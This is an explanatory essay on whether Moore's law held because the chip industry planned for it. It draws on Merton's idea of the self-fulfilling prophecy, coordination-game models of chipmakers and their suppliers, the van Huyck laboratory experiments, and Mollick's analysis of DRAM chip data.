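# Moore's law as a self-fulfilling industry roadmap

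## What Moore's law says, and what it means to call it self-fulfilling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, usually given as two years. Gordon Moore, a chemist, published the first version in 1965 while directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor. He later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, and he revised the law in 1975. Chips followed one version or another for about half a century.

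No known principle of physics fixes the interval. The economist Kenneth Flamm wrote in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004) that "there was nothing inevitable about Moore's Law". One common explanation of the steady pace is that chipmakers, their equipment suppliers and their customers all expected it, and produced it by planning for it. To judge that explanation, we need to know how firms make chips, fix what the law predicts, and define "self-fulfilling" in a way that a trend could fail to meet.

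### Chips, nodes and logarithmic paper

A component is a single electrical part. Moore's *1995 SPIE Speech* lists four kinds: transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors. Transistors, which act as switches, came to outnumber the others so heavily that modern counts usually include only transistors. A chip, or integrated circuit, has many components formed together on one piece of silicon. Manufacturers make chips on round slices of silicon called wafers, then cut each finished wafer into individual chips. Some chips are always faulty, and the share that work is called the yield.

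In Flamm's account, lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on the wafer, set the pace for the whole process, and a new generation of lithographic machines, with the materials and other equipment it needed, made up a technology node. Each node historically shrank the smallest features on a chip by about 30 percent. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each component took up about half as much area, and a chip of the same size could hold about twice as many components. The time from one node to the next, called the node interval, was typically three years until the 1990s.

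DRAM (dynamic random access memory), the standard computer memory chip, went into production in 1970 with a capacity of 1,024 bits. It sold in larger volumes than any other advanced chip, so makers usually used a new node for DRAM first, and observers came to measure progress by it. A new DRAM generation typically arrived every three years and held four times as much as the last. The node accounted for only a factor of two. By Flamm's figures, chip area grew by a factor of about 1.4 per generation, and cleverer layout accounted for the remaining factor of roughly 1.4. The interval between nodes and the doubling time of components per chip are therefore separate quantities, and neither can be inferred from the other alone.

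Engineers draw such trends on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis stands for multiplication by the same number. If a count starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T), and so log₂ N = log₂ N₀ + t/T.

The right-hand equation describes a straight line with slope 1/T. Steady percentage growth, which curves ever more steeply upward on ordinary graph paper, becomes a straight line, and any change in the growth rate shows up as a bend. Moore's 1965 graph had a base-two scale, on which each step is one doubling. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he conceded that the scale made it hard to see that he was extrapolating from sixty components to sixty thousand. Such a scale also makes a rough trend look smooth. A chip with 30 percent fewer components than predicted sits only half a doubling below the line, on an axis that covers sixteen doublings.

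### Three versions of the law

Moore wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) because the trade magazine *Electronics* asked him for a ten-year forecast. At the time, chips cost more than the same circuits wired from separate parts, and the main customer was the military. Moore wanted to persuade readers that chips would become the cheaper option, so he based his forecast on cost.

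Moore's argument was about how the cost per component varies with the number of components in a circuit. For simple circuits, adding components makes each one cheaper, because the same piece of silicon in the same package carries more of them. Past a certain number, yields fall so far that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized the cost of each was about ten in 1962, by his later estimate. In 1965 it was 50, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970. It had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components in 1975.

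Moore had little evidence for the trend. The Computer History Museum's *1965* page describes a line through five points, dated between 1959 and 1964. The first represented a single transistor, and Moore recalled that the last represented a chip of about sixty components that Fairchild had in its laboratory but had not yet put on sale.

Moore also gave few technical grounds for the rate. He argued that the 65,000-component chip would fit on a wafer with the dimensions already in use, and that makers could raise yields as high as was worthwhile. "Only the engineering effort is needed," he wrote. From the beginning, Moore was forecasting how much effort firms would find worthwhile, which their own expectations could influence.

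In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore reported that complexity had indeed doubled about every year. He expected growth to slow because tighter circuit layout, which had driven part of it, was close to its limit. He wrote that by the end of the decade the new rate "might approximate a doubling every two years". He allowed five years for the change because he expected a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to keep up the annual doubling a little longer. That chip failed commercially because stray radiation corrupted the stored data, and by his 2006 account the slower rate began at once.

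Neither paper contains the 18-month figure that newspapers and magazines have quoted most. Flamm traces it to DRAM, whose capacity quadrupled every three years, which is the same as doubling every 18 months. That also happens to be the average of Moore's two figures. Another account credits David House, an Intel executive, who was referring to chip performance, not the number of components per chip.

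The three versions sound alike and are far apart, as a conversion to yearly and ten-yearly growth makes plain.

| Version | Doubling time | Time to quadruple | Growth per year | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | 12 months | 2 years | 100% | about 1,000-fold |
| Popular use | 18 months | 3 years | 59% | about 100-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | 24 months | 4 years | 41% | 32-fold |

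Starting from 64 components in 1965, fifty years of growth would give about 2 billion components with doubling every two years, 690 billion with doubling every 18 months, and 72 quadrillion with doubling every year. In *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, a 2015 article in IEEE Spectrum, the lithography specialist Chris Mack wrote that makers could by then economically place more than 10 billion components on a logic chip (one that computes rather than stores). None of the three rates, held for the whole period, gives that figure. Mack also found that the rate that fits best depends on the product. Component counts had doubled about every two years on logic chips since the early 1970s, and about every 18 months on memory chips, mainly because memory chips are easier to design.

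People have since come to use the term even more loosely. Moore noted that they applied his name to almost anything in the industry that plotted as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Someone who can choose the version, product and quantity after the fact will seldom find the law wrong, so anyone claiming that belief in the law made it come true has to specify first which version they mean and which chips it covers.

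### What "self-fulfilling" requires

The term comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, whose essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) opens with a parable about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then makes the false belief true. He insisted that without the rumour the bank would have survived for many years. He also warned that whoever makes such a prophecy will cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. He contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

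It is awkward to call a forecast false on the day someone makes it. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), the sociologist Michael Biggs avoids this problem by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. For Moore's law to be self-fulfilling, firms must believe that components per chip will double every two years, set research budgets and launch dates to match, and thereby cause the count to double on that schedule. It must also be true that firms expecting a doubling every three years would have worked to a slower timetable and made slower progress.

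For Moore's law to be self-fulfilling, belief in it must have changed what firms did, and the pace of progress must have differed from what it would otherwise have been. The first condition is much easier to show. A computer maker that designs a machine around memory chips nobody sells yet, because it expects the trend to continue, has changed its conduct in response to the belief. But an astronomer who books telescope time for a comet's return has also acted on a forecast, and the comet comes back on the same day either way. Memos and speeches in which executives plan by Moore's law can therefore establish the first condition without settling the second.

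Biggs's strict definition adds a requirement that Moore's law probably doesn't meet. The people involved must misread the causation, as depositors do when they take the bank's collapse as proof that it was unsound. If everyone understands that a pattern holds only because everyone keeps to it, Biggs calls it a self-enforcing convention, such as driving on the left in Britain. Chip executives often had this understanding of Moore's law. Moore wrote in 2006 that the industry at first did not analyse its pace, then noticed a pattern and "deliberately tried to continue it". Writers on Moore's law mostly ignore Biggs's requirement and call a belief self-fulfilling if it comes true because people act on it and would otherwise have been false. That looser sense is the useful one here, because chips improved at the same pace whether or not the engineers understood their own part in the trend. A trend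 that stays steady because firms adjust their effort to hit an expected pace may be called target-driven.

Moore's main example doesn't fit the definition well. He wrote that once the industry had fully recognised that a new process generation arrived every three years, firms began to move every two years "to get a bit ahead of the competition". He offered this as strong evidence that awareness of the trend drove the industry, and it may be. But the firms had recognised a three-year interval, and by acting on it they made it wrong. Merton had a separate term, "suicidal prophecy", for a prediction that fails because it changes behaviour. A belief can therefore affect the pace of progress without being self-fulfilling.

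### Rate, regularity and duration

People who call Moore's law self-fulfilling may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One claim is that the expected doubling time determined the actual one. Flamm comes close to this when he interprets the law, up to the 1980s, as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". He suggests that companies kept to the timetable because they believed their competitors would, and probably not because it was the most profitable schedule in itself. If so, a different shared belief could have produced a different speed. The natural test is whether expectations changed before the pace did.

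Another claim is that a shared plan made progress more regular. Suppose that without one, makers would have introduced four successive nodes after gaps of one, four, one and two years. A shared plan might space them two years apart. The average rate would be the same in both cases. Evidence that firms hurried back to the original schedule after a delay, instead of continuing from where they were, would support this claim.

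The claim about duration is that progress would have slowed sooner if nobody had felt bound to keep it up. Mack's account in IEEE Spectrum leans toward this view, describing engineers and companies who "did their best to keep it going" for fear of falling behind. The later years matter most to this claim, because each shrink had become harder by then and a firm with no target to meet might reasonably have waited.

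A shared timetable might make progress steadier but slower if it led the fastest firm to wait for suppliers who were working to the published date.

Several other explanations for the steady pace don't depend on the prediction influencing anyone. For decades a smaller transistor was also faster and used less power, a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, so shrinking transistors was worthwhile regardless of any prediction. As the market grew, sales of each generation of chips may have paid for the next; by Moore's figures, the industry's revenue rose a hundredfold between Intel's founding in 1968 and 2004. Rising research spending could have kept the pace constant even as each doubling became harder. The pace may also seem steady partly because writers choose chips that fall near the trend line and restate the law when the line moves.

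Research spending is the least clear-cut of these rival explanations. Firms may have spent more because larger markets made it profitable, in which case the belief did not cause the spending, or because they were determined to stay on schedule, in which case the spending was how the belief came true. Research budgets would rise in either case, so a rise doesn't show which explanation is right.

If technical opportunity kept the line straight, forecasters need to study how much more improvement physics allows. If planning did, a long straight line is weaker evidence about the future than it looks, because the effort needed to keep it straight may have been growing without showing on the graph.

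According to Mack's figures for 2015, the cost of making a given area of finished silicon had risen about 10 percent a year over the previous decade, while the area of a transistor had shrunk about 25 percent a year. Each transistor therefore still became some 17 percent cheaper annually. If the cost of silicon had risen by a third each year instead, transistors would not have become cheaper, and chipmakers would have lost their main commercial reason for moving to the next node. Planning can keep the industry on Moore's law only while companies can afford the next step and still think it worth the money.

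## How a shared timetable could keep itself true, in theory

Some patterns of technical change may last for decades because people expect them to. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) made this argument in *Knowing Machines* against economists such as Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who had written of "natural trajectories" in technology. The phrase suggests that a technology, once started, will continue along a set path without further effort. MacKenzie agreed that a pattern of technical change has momentum, "but never momentum of its own". Engineers and investors have to keep working to sustain it, and they do so partly because they expect everyone else to.

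MacKenzie's best evidence came from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed that speeds would rise about tenfold every five years, and designers used that figure to estimate how fast their competitors' next machines would be. The designer of the ETA 10 supercomputer told MacKenzie he had decided that it must run ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told the designer to expect a fourfold gain from better chips, so he planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by using more processors in parallel.

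Supercomputer designers also aimed for the speed they all expected rather than the highest they could imagine. A more ambitious machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few supercomputers sold for over $20 million. If chipmakers treated Moore's law the same way, it set a maximum pace as well as a minimum, and new nodes should seldom have arrived early.

MacKenzie calls such a pattern an institution and compares it to money, which works only while enough people believe it will keep working. An institution can last without anyone liking it. Many workers and some managers disliked the mechanization of factory work, but firms mechanized because they assumed competitors would do so and drive them out of business if they didn't.

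For chips, though, MacKenzie offered only an analogy. He wrote that there was scarcely any published research on what determined the Moore's law pattern. He also described the law as an annual doubling that had held up remarkably well, although Moore had announced a slower rate in 1975. If anyone kept planning for annual doubling after that, their planning did not make it come true.

MacKenzie also did not claim that belief is enough. In the 1960s people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they had for decades, but airliners did not. The writer Kevin Kelly gives the reverse case on his website, The Technium. A curve of past progress, extended forward, implied that people would reach the Moon some thirty years before even the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke expected it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the date the curve projected for a launch, and Americans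 landed on the Moon twelve years later. Kelly asks whether the curve was self-fulfilling or revealed a trend rooted in technology itself. Expectation can hardly have produced a date that even enthusiasts thought far too early. Since a trend can evidently hold without belief or fail despite it, a straight line on a graph is no evidence of whether belief played a part.

### How an expectation becomes an obligation

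The argument has to explain how a belief that chips will improve leads people to do the work of improving them. Harro van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that this happens when promises are turned into requirements. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the process as a cycle. Someone offers a vague picture of what a technology might do. Others derive specific functions from it, and those functions justify a funded project with some protection from outside pressure. As the cycle repeats, the gap between the promise and the working technology may narrow, though it doesn't always. In a 1998 chapter, van Lente and the sociologist Arie Rip called expectations "prospective structures", meaning outlines of the future that people then fill in.

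Moore's law was an unusually easy promise to convert into a target, because it came with a number and a date. A laboratory that hears a forecast that memory chips will hold four times as much in three years immediately knows what to aim for. A passage that a blog posted under the names of Disco and van der Meulen (2009) describes how firms, governments and laboratories act on the law. Firms use it to decide whether to develop products, such as calculators or compact disc players, that need chips of the predicted capacity. Governments offer subsidies so that their own firms will not miss the predicted value. Laboratories also plan by the law, and work harder when a chip looks likely to miss its specification on the predicted date.

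That last claim is valuable because it specifies when effort should rise. Many explanations allow for growing research budgets, but few imply that budgets jump because a chip is about to be late. However, the passage gives no spending figures to support the claim, and a project manager who knew nothing about Moore's law might also hire more engineers to satisfy an angry customer.

A shared vision can also gain strength for some years and then more or less suddenly stop motivating anyone, a cycle of hype and disappointment that Borup and Konrad describe. So the theory has to explain why the expectation behind Moore's law lasted. In *Processes of entanglement*, Rip observes that joint timetables have become fashionable in many new fields and that many of them "remain paper exercises". He attributes the chip industry's success to "anticipatory coordination", in which firms that look ahead and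 adjust to one another's plans become so dependent on each other that none can easily move alone.

Rip dates the self-fulfilling effect from the late 1970s and links it to the industry roadmap, a published, jointly written timetable of the technical capabilities chipmakers will need. But according to Flamm, the first national roadmap appeared only in 1992. If firms held one another to the pace before then, they must have done so less formally.

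### Competitors who watch each other

Flamm's explanation for the years before the roadmaps was that each maker kept pace because it expected its competitors to. An example with invented numbers shows what has to be true for this to work.

Suppose two memory makers can each launch the next chip in two years or in three. If both take three years, each earns 6. If both hurry and take two, higher costs and shorter product lives reduce this to 4 each. A maker that hurries alone earns 5, while the slower one loses most of its customers and earns 1. Each maker therefore does best by matching the other. Both taking two years and both taking three are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each maker expects the other to do.

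If r is the chance that the competitor hurries, then hurrying earns 4r + 5(1 − r) on average, and taking three years earns r + 6(1 − r). Hurrying is the better choice when r exceeds one quarter. A maker can therefore be better off hurrying even if it thinks its competitor will probably take three years, because being late alone earns only 1. Both makers may end up with 4 when they could have had 6, which fits Flamm's suggestion that the timetable was not the most profitable one in itself.

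But suppose a maker that hurries alone earns 8 instead of 5. Hurrying is now more profitable whatever the competitor does, so both makers hurry and no forecast would change their minds. This is ordinary competition, and it doesn't depend on belief in Moore's law. Derek Jones describes roughly this incentive in *Moore's law was a socially constructed project*, on Shape of Code. The first processor maker to halve the size of a transistor could produce about twice as many chips, at a lower cost each, and charge more for them because they ran faster. Evidence that makers raced, as they did to sell the 64K memory chip around 1980, therefore cannot establish that they raced because of a shared expectation. To establish that, a historian has to find out whether they would have slowed down if they had expected their competitors to.

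### Suppliers who wait for each other

Chipmakers also depend on other firms. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*, a set of talk slides (Flamm, 2004), traces how work that single firms once did, from materials to finished product, was divided among specialized firms. Assembly and testing split off in the 1960s, and materials and equipment in the 1970s. Firms that only designed chips appeared in the 1980s, and firms that only manufactured them in the 1990s. By then only the very largest companies tried to coordinate a new generation of technology internally, at great expense and with much of the benefit going to others.

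A new node needs tools, materials and designs that are worth little unless all of them are ready. The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, points out that the organizations developing them depend on one another but can't see much of one another's work. A shared target lets each of them know what to aim for. Mody thinks that even chief executives were largely locked into the pace, because they believed their collaborators and competitors were locked in.

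The suppliers' problem can be modelled as a game in which a node arrives only when the slowest supplier is ready. Each supplier earns revenue of 10 if the node arrives in two years and 7 if it takes three. Developing a tool costs 4 if done in two years and 2 if done in three. A supplier's profit then depends on its own choice and on whether all the others are on time.

| | All the others are fast | At least one other is slow |
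|---|---|---|
| This supplier is fast | 10 − 4 = 6 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| This supplier is slow | 7 − 2 = 5 | 7 − 2 = 5 |

If everyone is fast, each supplier earns 6, and any supplier that slowed down alone would drop to 5. If everyone is slow, each earns 5, and any supplier that sped up alone would drop to 3, because it would pay for a fast tool and then wait a year for the others. Both outcomes are stable, so an industry could stay in either for decades with the same engineers and physics.

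Let q be the chance that all the others are on time. Going fast earns 6q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 3q, and going slow earns 5, so going fast earns at least as much only if q is at least 2/3. If each of n other suppliers is on time with probability p, independently of the rest, then q is pⁿ. To go fast, a supplier that depends on two others must think each is at least about 82 percent likely to be on time, since 0.82 × 0.82 is about 0.67. If it depends on ten others, the threshold for each rises to about 96 percent.

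Even high trust in each supplier can therefore be too little. If each of ten other suppliers is 90 percent reliable, the chance that all ten are on time is only 35 percent. Going fast would then earn about 4 on average, so a sensible supplier would go slow and earn 5. A fairly small doubt is enough to slow down suppliers who need each other, while a one-in-four suspicion was enough to keep competitors going fast. Competition can sustain a fast schedule on its own, but specialization made the industry depend more on mutual trust, which made an explicit timetable more useful.

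In this game a public announcement can help, even without a contract. A supplier that plans to be slow earns 5 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to be fast. A supplier that plans to be fast wants the others to know. The others therefore have some reason to believe a promise of speed, and if they do, they have reason to keep pace. Flamm describes a similar case from the 1990s, when a major group of chipmakers announced specific new targets. He suggests that the announcement may have sped up the cycle by giving suppliers a credible reason to think it would speed up. He adds that it may be impossible to separate this effect from the effect of the practical coordination that accompanied the announcement.

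In practice, a toolmaker that admits it is running late may lose the order to a competitor, so it will keep promising the original date for as long as it can. The reliability figures above also assume that delays are independent, but one unsolved problem in lithography can delay everyone at once. Suppliers facing a common obstacle are more likely to be all on time or all late, so the trust required in each one is lower than 96 percent.

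### What people did in the laboratory

Economists call the common feature of these games strategic complementarity, meaning that the more others do, the more each player gains by doing the same. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) note that existing models of research competition and technology adoption have this feature. Because theory shows only that several outcomes are stable, the same team had earlier tested which one people reach.

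For the experiments in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, the researchers put students into groups of 14 to 16. In each round, everyone privately chose a whole number from 1 to 7, then learned the lowest number that anyone in the group had chosen. They could not talk to each other. The payment for each round, in dollars, was

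0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

If everyone chose 7, each person earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned $0.10. As with the suppliers, the slowest member set the result for everyone, and high effort was wasted unless all the others matched it. Any number from 1 to 7 was stable if the whole group chose it.

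Seven groups played ten rounds. In the first round about a third of the students chose 7 and hardly anyone chose 1. The lowest number soon fell to 1 in every group, and by the tenth round 72 percent of students chose 1. When the researchers removed the charge for choosing a high number, most students moved up to 7. Most pairs also reached 7 when the same two people stayed together.

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, noted that the players systematically favoured some stable outcomes over others, which standard refinements of game theory did not explain. The cause appeared to be uncertainty about what other players would do. The payoffs in the supplier game fit the difference between pairs and groups. Moving up by one number cost 10 cents and brought in 20 cents if everyone else moved too, so a player broke even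 if the chance of that was 50 percent. A player in a pair therefore had to be 50 percent sure of one person, while a player in a group of 16 had to be about 95 percent sure of each of the 15 others.

On this evidence, a dozen chip suppliers who merely hoped for the best would be more likely to drift into a slow schedule than to keep up a fast one. That counts against any version of the theory in which Moore's law continued just because everybody had heard of it. But the industry had advantages that the students lacked. Its members talked to each other and signed contracts, they had seen earlier nodes arrive roughly when expected, and a large customer could pay a nervous supplier to be ready early. Some economists also now see coordination failure as the exception, both in experiments and outside them. The experiments are a reason to search the historical record for whatever made each supplier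 so confident in the others.

### A straight line and a rising bill

An industry that agrees on a pace must also fund the research needed to keep it. Research productivity is the rate of technical progress per unit of research effort. If each reduction in transistor size is harder than the last, productivity falls, and keeping a constant pace takes more and more effort.

Write g for the pace, in doublings per year, a for research productivity and E for effort. Then

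g = a × E.

Suppose productivity falls 7 percent a year, close to the rate that economists have since estimated for chips. After t years it is 0.93ᵗ times its starting value. If firms hold g at half a doubling a year, effort must grow to 1/0.93ᵗ times its starting value. Since 1/0.93 is about 1.075, effort must rise about 7.5 percent every year. It doubles in a little under ten years and reaches 38 times its original level after fifty, while the graph of components per chip remains a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

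If nobody is committed to the pace and effort stays constant, the doubling time grows from two years at the start to about four after a decade and more than eight after two decades. The firms would never get more than about seven further doublings, however long they continued. The technology is the same in both cases, and the only difference is how firms respond as progress becomes harder.

| Years from start | Effort needed to keep a two-year doubling | Doubling time if effort stays constant |
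|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 years |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.1 years |
| 20 | 4.3 | 8.5 years |
| 30 | 8.8 | 17.6 years |
| 50 | 38 | 75 years |

The graph doesn't show this extra effort, and even rising research spending doesn't prove that firms were chasing a target. Moore's figure of a hundredfold rise in revenue between 1968 and 2004 is about 13.6 percent a year. An industry growing that fast could increase its research effort by 7.5 percent a year while spending a smaller share of its sales on it, if the cost of each researcher stayed the same. Ordinary reinvestment might therefore have been enough to keep the line straight during those decades.

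Once sales grow more slowly than research effort, research takes up a growing share of revenue. If revenue grows 5 percent a year and effort must grow 7.5 percent, that share doubles about every 29 years. If revenue stops growing, it doubles in under ten. Firms can tolerate this for a while by merging, sharing development costs or asking governments for money, but they can't do so indefinitely, and believing in the timetable doesn't lower the cost of research.

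The game with suppliers has a similar limit. Arriving a year earlier was worth 3 to each supplier, and developing a tool quickly cost an extra 2. If that extra cost rose above 3, a supplier would lose money by going fast even if it fully trusted the others to do the same, and the fast outcome would no longer be stable. A published timetable can persuade suppliers that others will be ready, but that gives them no reason to go fast if doing so costs more than it earns.

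Customers also have less reason to move to a new node if it doesn't make each transistor cheaper. Jones reproduces estimates of what a manufacturer would charge for a chip with a fixed number of transistors at successive nodes. The price fell from $2,433 at the 90-nanometre node, in mass production from 2004, to $233 at the 7-nanometre node in 2018, but was $238 at the 5-nanometre node in 2020. A customer might still pay for the newer chip to get more speed or use less power.

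Physics can end the process more abruptly. If productivity halves in one year because a material or a printing method has reached its limit, effort has to double in that year to maintain the pace. If productivity drops to zero, no amount of effort can maintain it. The self-fulfilling account therefore assumes that the next step is possible. It can explain why a feasible step took firms two years when it might have taken three.

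### A delay of six months

The clearest test of whether firms were aiming at a line is what happened after they missed it. Suppose new nodes are due in years 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the one due in year 4 arrives six months late. If firms are working to fixed dates, they will hurry, and the next node will still arrive in year 6, after a gap of only 18 months. Statisticians call such a series trend-reverting because it returns to its old line after a delay or a lead. If instead each node takes about two years from the one before, the next will arrive around year 6.5 and the one after around year 8.5. This kind of series is a random walk with drift, which grows at a steady average rate but never makes up a delay or gives back a lead.

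With D for the date of the kth node, and u and e for chance errors, full recovery and a random walk look like this:

Full recovery: Dₖ = 2k + uₖ

Random walk with drift: Dₖ = Dₖ₋₁ + 2 + eₖ

The difference grows with time. If the typical chance error is six months, an industry that always recovers will typically reach the sixteenth node within about six months of its date. In a random walk, independent errors add up with the square root of their number, so the typical gap after sixteen nodes is 4 × 6 = 24 months. Recovery also affects the intervals between nodes. A short interval tends to follow a long one because firms make up the lost time, and the correlation between neighbouring intervals is −0.5, compared with zero in a random walk.

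The test is informative about expected dates, but firms may share an expectation only about the interval between nodes. Suppliers who start afresh after each node, and trust one another to be ready two years later, keep up a two-year pace because they expect it. If one node is late, they count two years from its arrival and do not make up the delay. The trend is then a random walk, but it is still self-fulfilling. Evidence that delays persisted would therefore refute the claim that firms returned to a fixed schedule, but not the claim that shared expectations set the pace.

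Recovery after a delay is ambiguous too. Large chipmakers have separate teams working on successive nodes at the same time. If a factory problem delays one node but not the next team's work, the later node may arrive on its original date without any special effort. Wrong dates in the data can also look like recovery. If a node's recorded date is six months too late and its successor's is correct, a long interval will appear to be followed by a short one. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs to know what firms did after the delay as well as when the next node came. Extra staff and money, or an order to skip a planned stage, would suggest that firms were working to a target.

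Half a century of chipmaking, at two or three years per node, also gives only about twenty intervals to study, so a measured correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.4. Full recovery would produce a correlation of −0.5, just large enough to distinguish from zero. If firms made up only half of the remaining delay with each new node, the correlation would be −0.25, too small to detect with twenty intervals.

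### What each explanation predicts

The rival explanations also imply different things about spending, changes in the expected pace and how the trend ends. In the table, a shared calendar means fixed dates, and a shared interval means a usual gap between nodes with no fixed dates.

| Explanation | After a six-month delay | Research effort | If firms come to expect a faster pace | How the trend ends |
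|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared calendar | Firms make up the time | Rises over the years, and jumps when a node is late | Nodes arrive faster, if feasible | Late, with spending very high |
| Shared interval | The delay remains | Rises as progress becomes harder | Nodes arrive faster, if feasible | Late, with spending very high |
| Technical opportunity | The delay remains, unless work on the next node continued | Need not rise while easy improvements last | No effect | Progress slows as improvements run out |
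| Growing demand | The delay remains, unless work on the next node continued | Follows sales | No effect unless sales change | Progress slows after sales do |
| Selective choice of chips | The delay disappears when writers choose another chip | No particular pattern | No effect on chips | Writers restate the law |

The table omits several commonly cited kinds of evidence, including a long straight trend line and executives' statements that they planned by Moore's law, because they are consistent with every row. Mollick (2006) reports the usual argument that predictions made with the law become production goals, which then seem to confirm it. He finds such praise hard to reconcile with the law's record of accuracy. If that record is poor, the goals cannot have been as binding as the argument implies.

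The timing of research spending is better evidence of the timetable's influence than the total. In a downturn, a firm that spends in proportion to sales will cut research, while a firm that fears missing the next date will try to protect it. Protected spending is still not conclusive evidence, because a firm may also keep its laboratory open in a slump to be ready for the recovery.

The best evidence would be a change in the expected pace while technical opportunity, sales and competition held steady. If nodes then began to arrive at the new pace, belief would be the most likely cause. The chip industry moved from a three-year to a two-year cycle in the 1990s, soon after its firms began to coordinate their research more formally. But Flamm points out that South Korean producers had become major competitors by then and Taiwanese makers were rapidly gaining ground, which gave American firms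 a good reason to hurry regardless of any shared timetable.

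## How regular the doubling was, from chip data

If a shared timetable kept chips improving at an even pace, records of actual chips should show it. Most published graphs of Moore's law do show an even pace, but some of that evenness comes from how the people who drew them chose which chips to include, what to measure and which year to assign each chip.

### Forty-three memory chips

Mollick fitted an exponential curve to the density of 43 DRAM memory chips from five generations, introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. Density doubled about every 26 months, and the curve accounted for 76 percent of the variation.

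He also gave the growth rate as 31 percent a year, which agrees with a doubling time of 26 months only if the rate is compounded continuously. A continuous rate of 31 percent produces about 36 percent growth over a full year, close to the roughly 38 percent implied by an exact 26-month doubling. With year-over-year growth of only 31 percent, doubling would take 31 months.

The 18-month doubling that Flamm gives for DRAM capacity appears to conflict with Mollick's result, mostly because Mollick counted transistors per square millimetre rather than per chip. DRAM chips were also getting larger, so density rose by a factor of only about 2.9 every three years. That is a doubling every 24 months, close to Mollick's figure.

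The fit is looser than 76 percent may suggest. If the chips were spread evenly over seventeen years and Mollick fitted the logarithm of density, the unexplained 24 percent means that a typical chip lay about 1.3 doublings from the curve, or nearly three years early or late. Some of this scatter probably arose because makers kept selling one generation after the next had appeared. A high percentage is also easy to get, because density grew more than two-hundredfold over the period, and anything that grows that much will lie fairly close to a rising curve even if the individual steps are uneven.

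Mollick did not regard the 26-month doubling time as a successful prediction. Moore had said in 1975 only that the new doubling time would be closer to two years than one, so people could call any steady rate in that range Moore's law after observing it.

### The chips missing from Moore's graph

Moore's own data were much thinner. The graph in his 1975 paper has a few points from the early 1960s, none from 1965 to 1968, and a cluster from the early 1970s, with a straight line through both groups. Mollick found the reason for the gap in a 1979 paper by Moore, who had struggled to find any chip from those years whose complexity came near the limit of what makers could produce. Moore was plotting that limit, so he left out less complex chips. Mollick concluded that they would have fallen below the line, though he could not find the component counts to show by how much.

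Readers lost sight of this choice in 1977, when Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, used the same graph in articles for *Science* and *Scientific American*. Moore had labelled it as a count for "complex integrated circuits". In *Science*, Noyce labelled it only as circuit complexity against time of introduction, which suggests chips in general. Noyce was also the first to use the phrase "Moore's law" in a general publication, and in 1981 an industry analyst reported that other writers had widely copied his graphs. Mollick thinks these two articles established the popular belief in an unbroken trend, but he admits the evidence is circumstantial.

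Ordinary chips had far fewer components than the limit. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) describes a graph on which Moore plotted Intel's chips of 1977 and 1978. Most had a tenth, a hundredth or even a thousandth of the maximum number of components shown by the line. At one doubling every two years, a tenfold increase takes more than six years.

Moore also explained in his 1979 paper why makers fell short in the 1960s. A complex chip needed more connecting wires than its package could carry. Customers also wanted many specialized designs, and Moore remembered discussing how to produce several hundred new types a week in batches of only 10 to 100. Calculators and memory chips solved this problem because each design sold in large numbers.

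Component counts fell behind for several years and then fully recovered. Moore's explanation is that manufacturing methods kept improving during the gap, and the counts caught up once makers had products that could use those methods. This explanation doesn't involve firms working to fixed dates, although someone who saw only the counts might think they had been.

### Where the first sixteen doublings came from

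In 1975 Moore also asked what had caused the growth, which he took to be about 65,000-fold since 1959. Flamm restates Moore's method as a formula:

components per chip = k × (area of chip ÷ area per component)

Moore could measure chip areas, and the largest chips had grown about 20-fold as manufacturing defects became rarer. In his *1995 SPIE Speech*, he gave much of the credit to a change in lithography, from pressing a patterned mask against the wafer to projecting the pattern with light. Lines on a chip had also narrowed, from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. He estimated from the trend in line width and spacing that density had risen 32-fold.

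Together these two gains accounted for a factor of 640, which left a factor of about 100 unexplained. Moore attributed the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", represented by k in the formula. Designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components.

| Source of growth | Increase, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Moore's expectation in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
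| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | Same pace for several years |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | Same pace for the near future |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100-fold | 6.7 | At most another factor of four |
| Total | about 65,000-fold | 16 | A doubling about every two years by 1980 |

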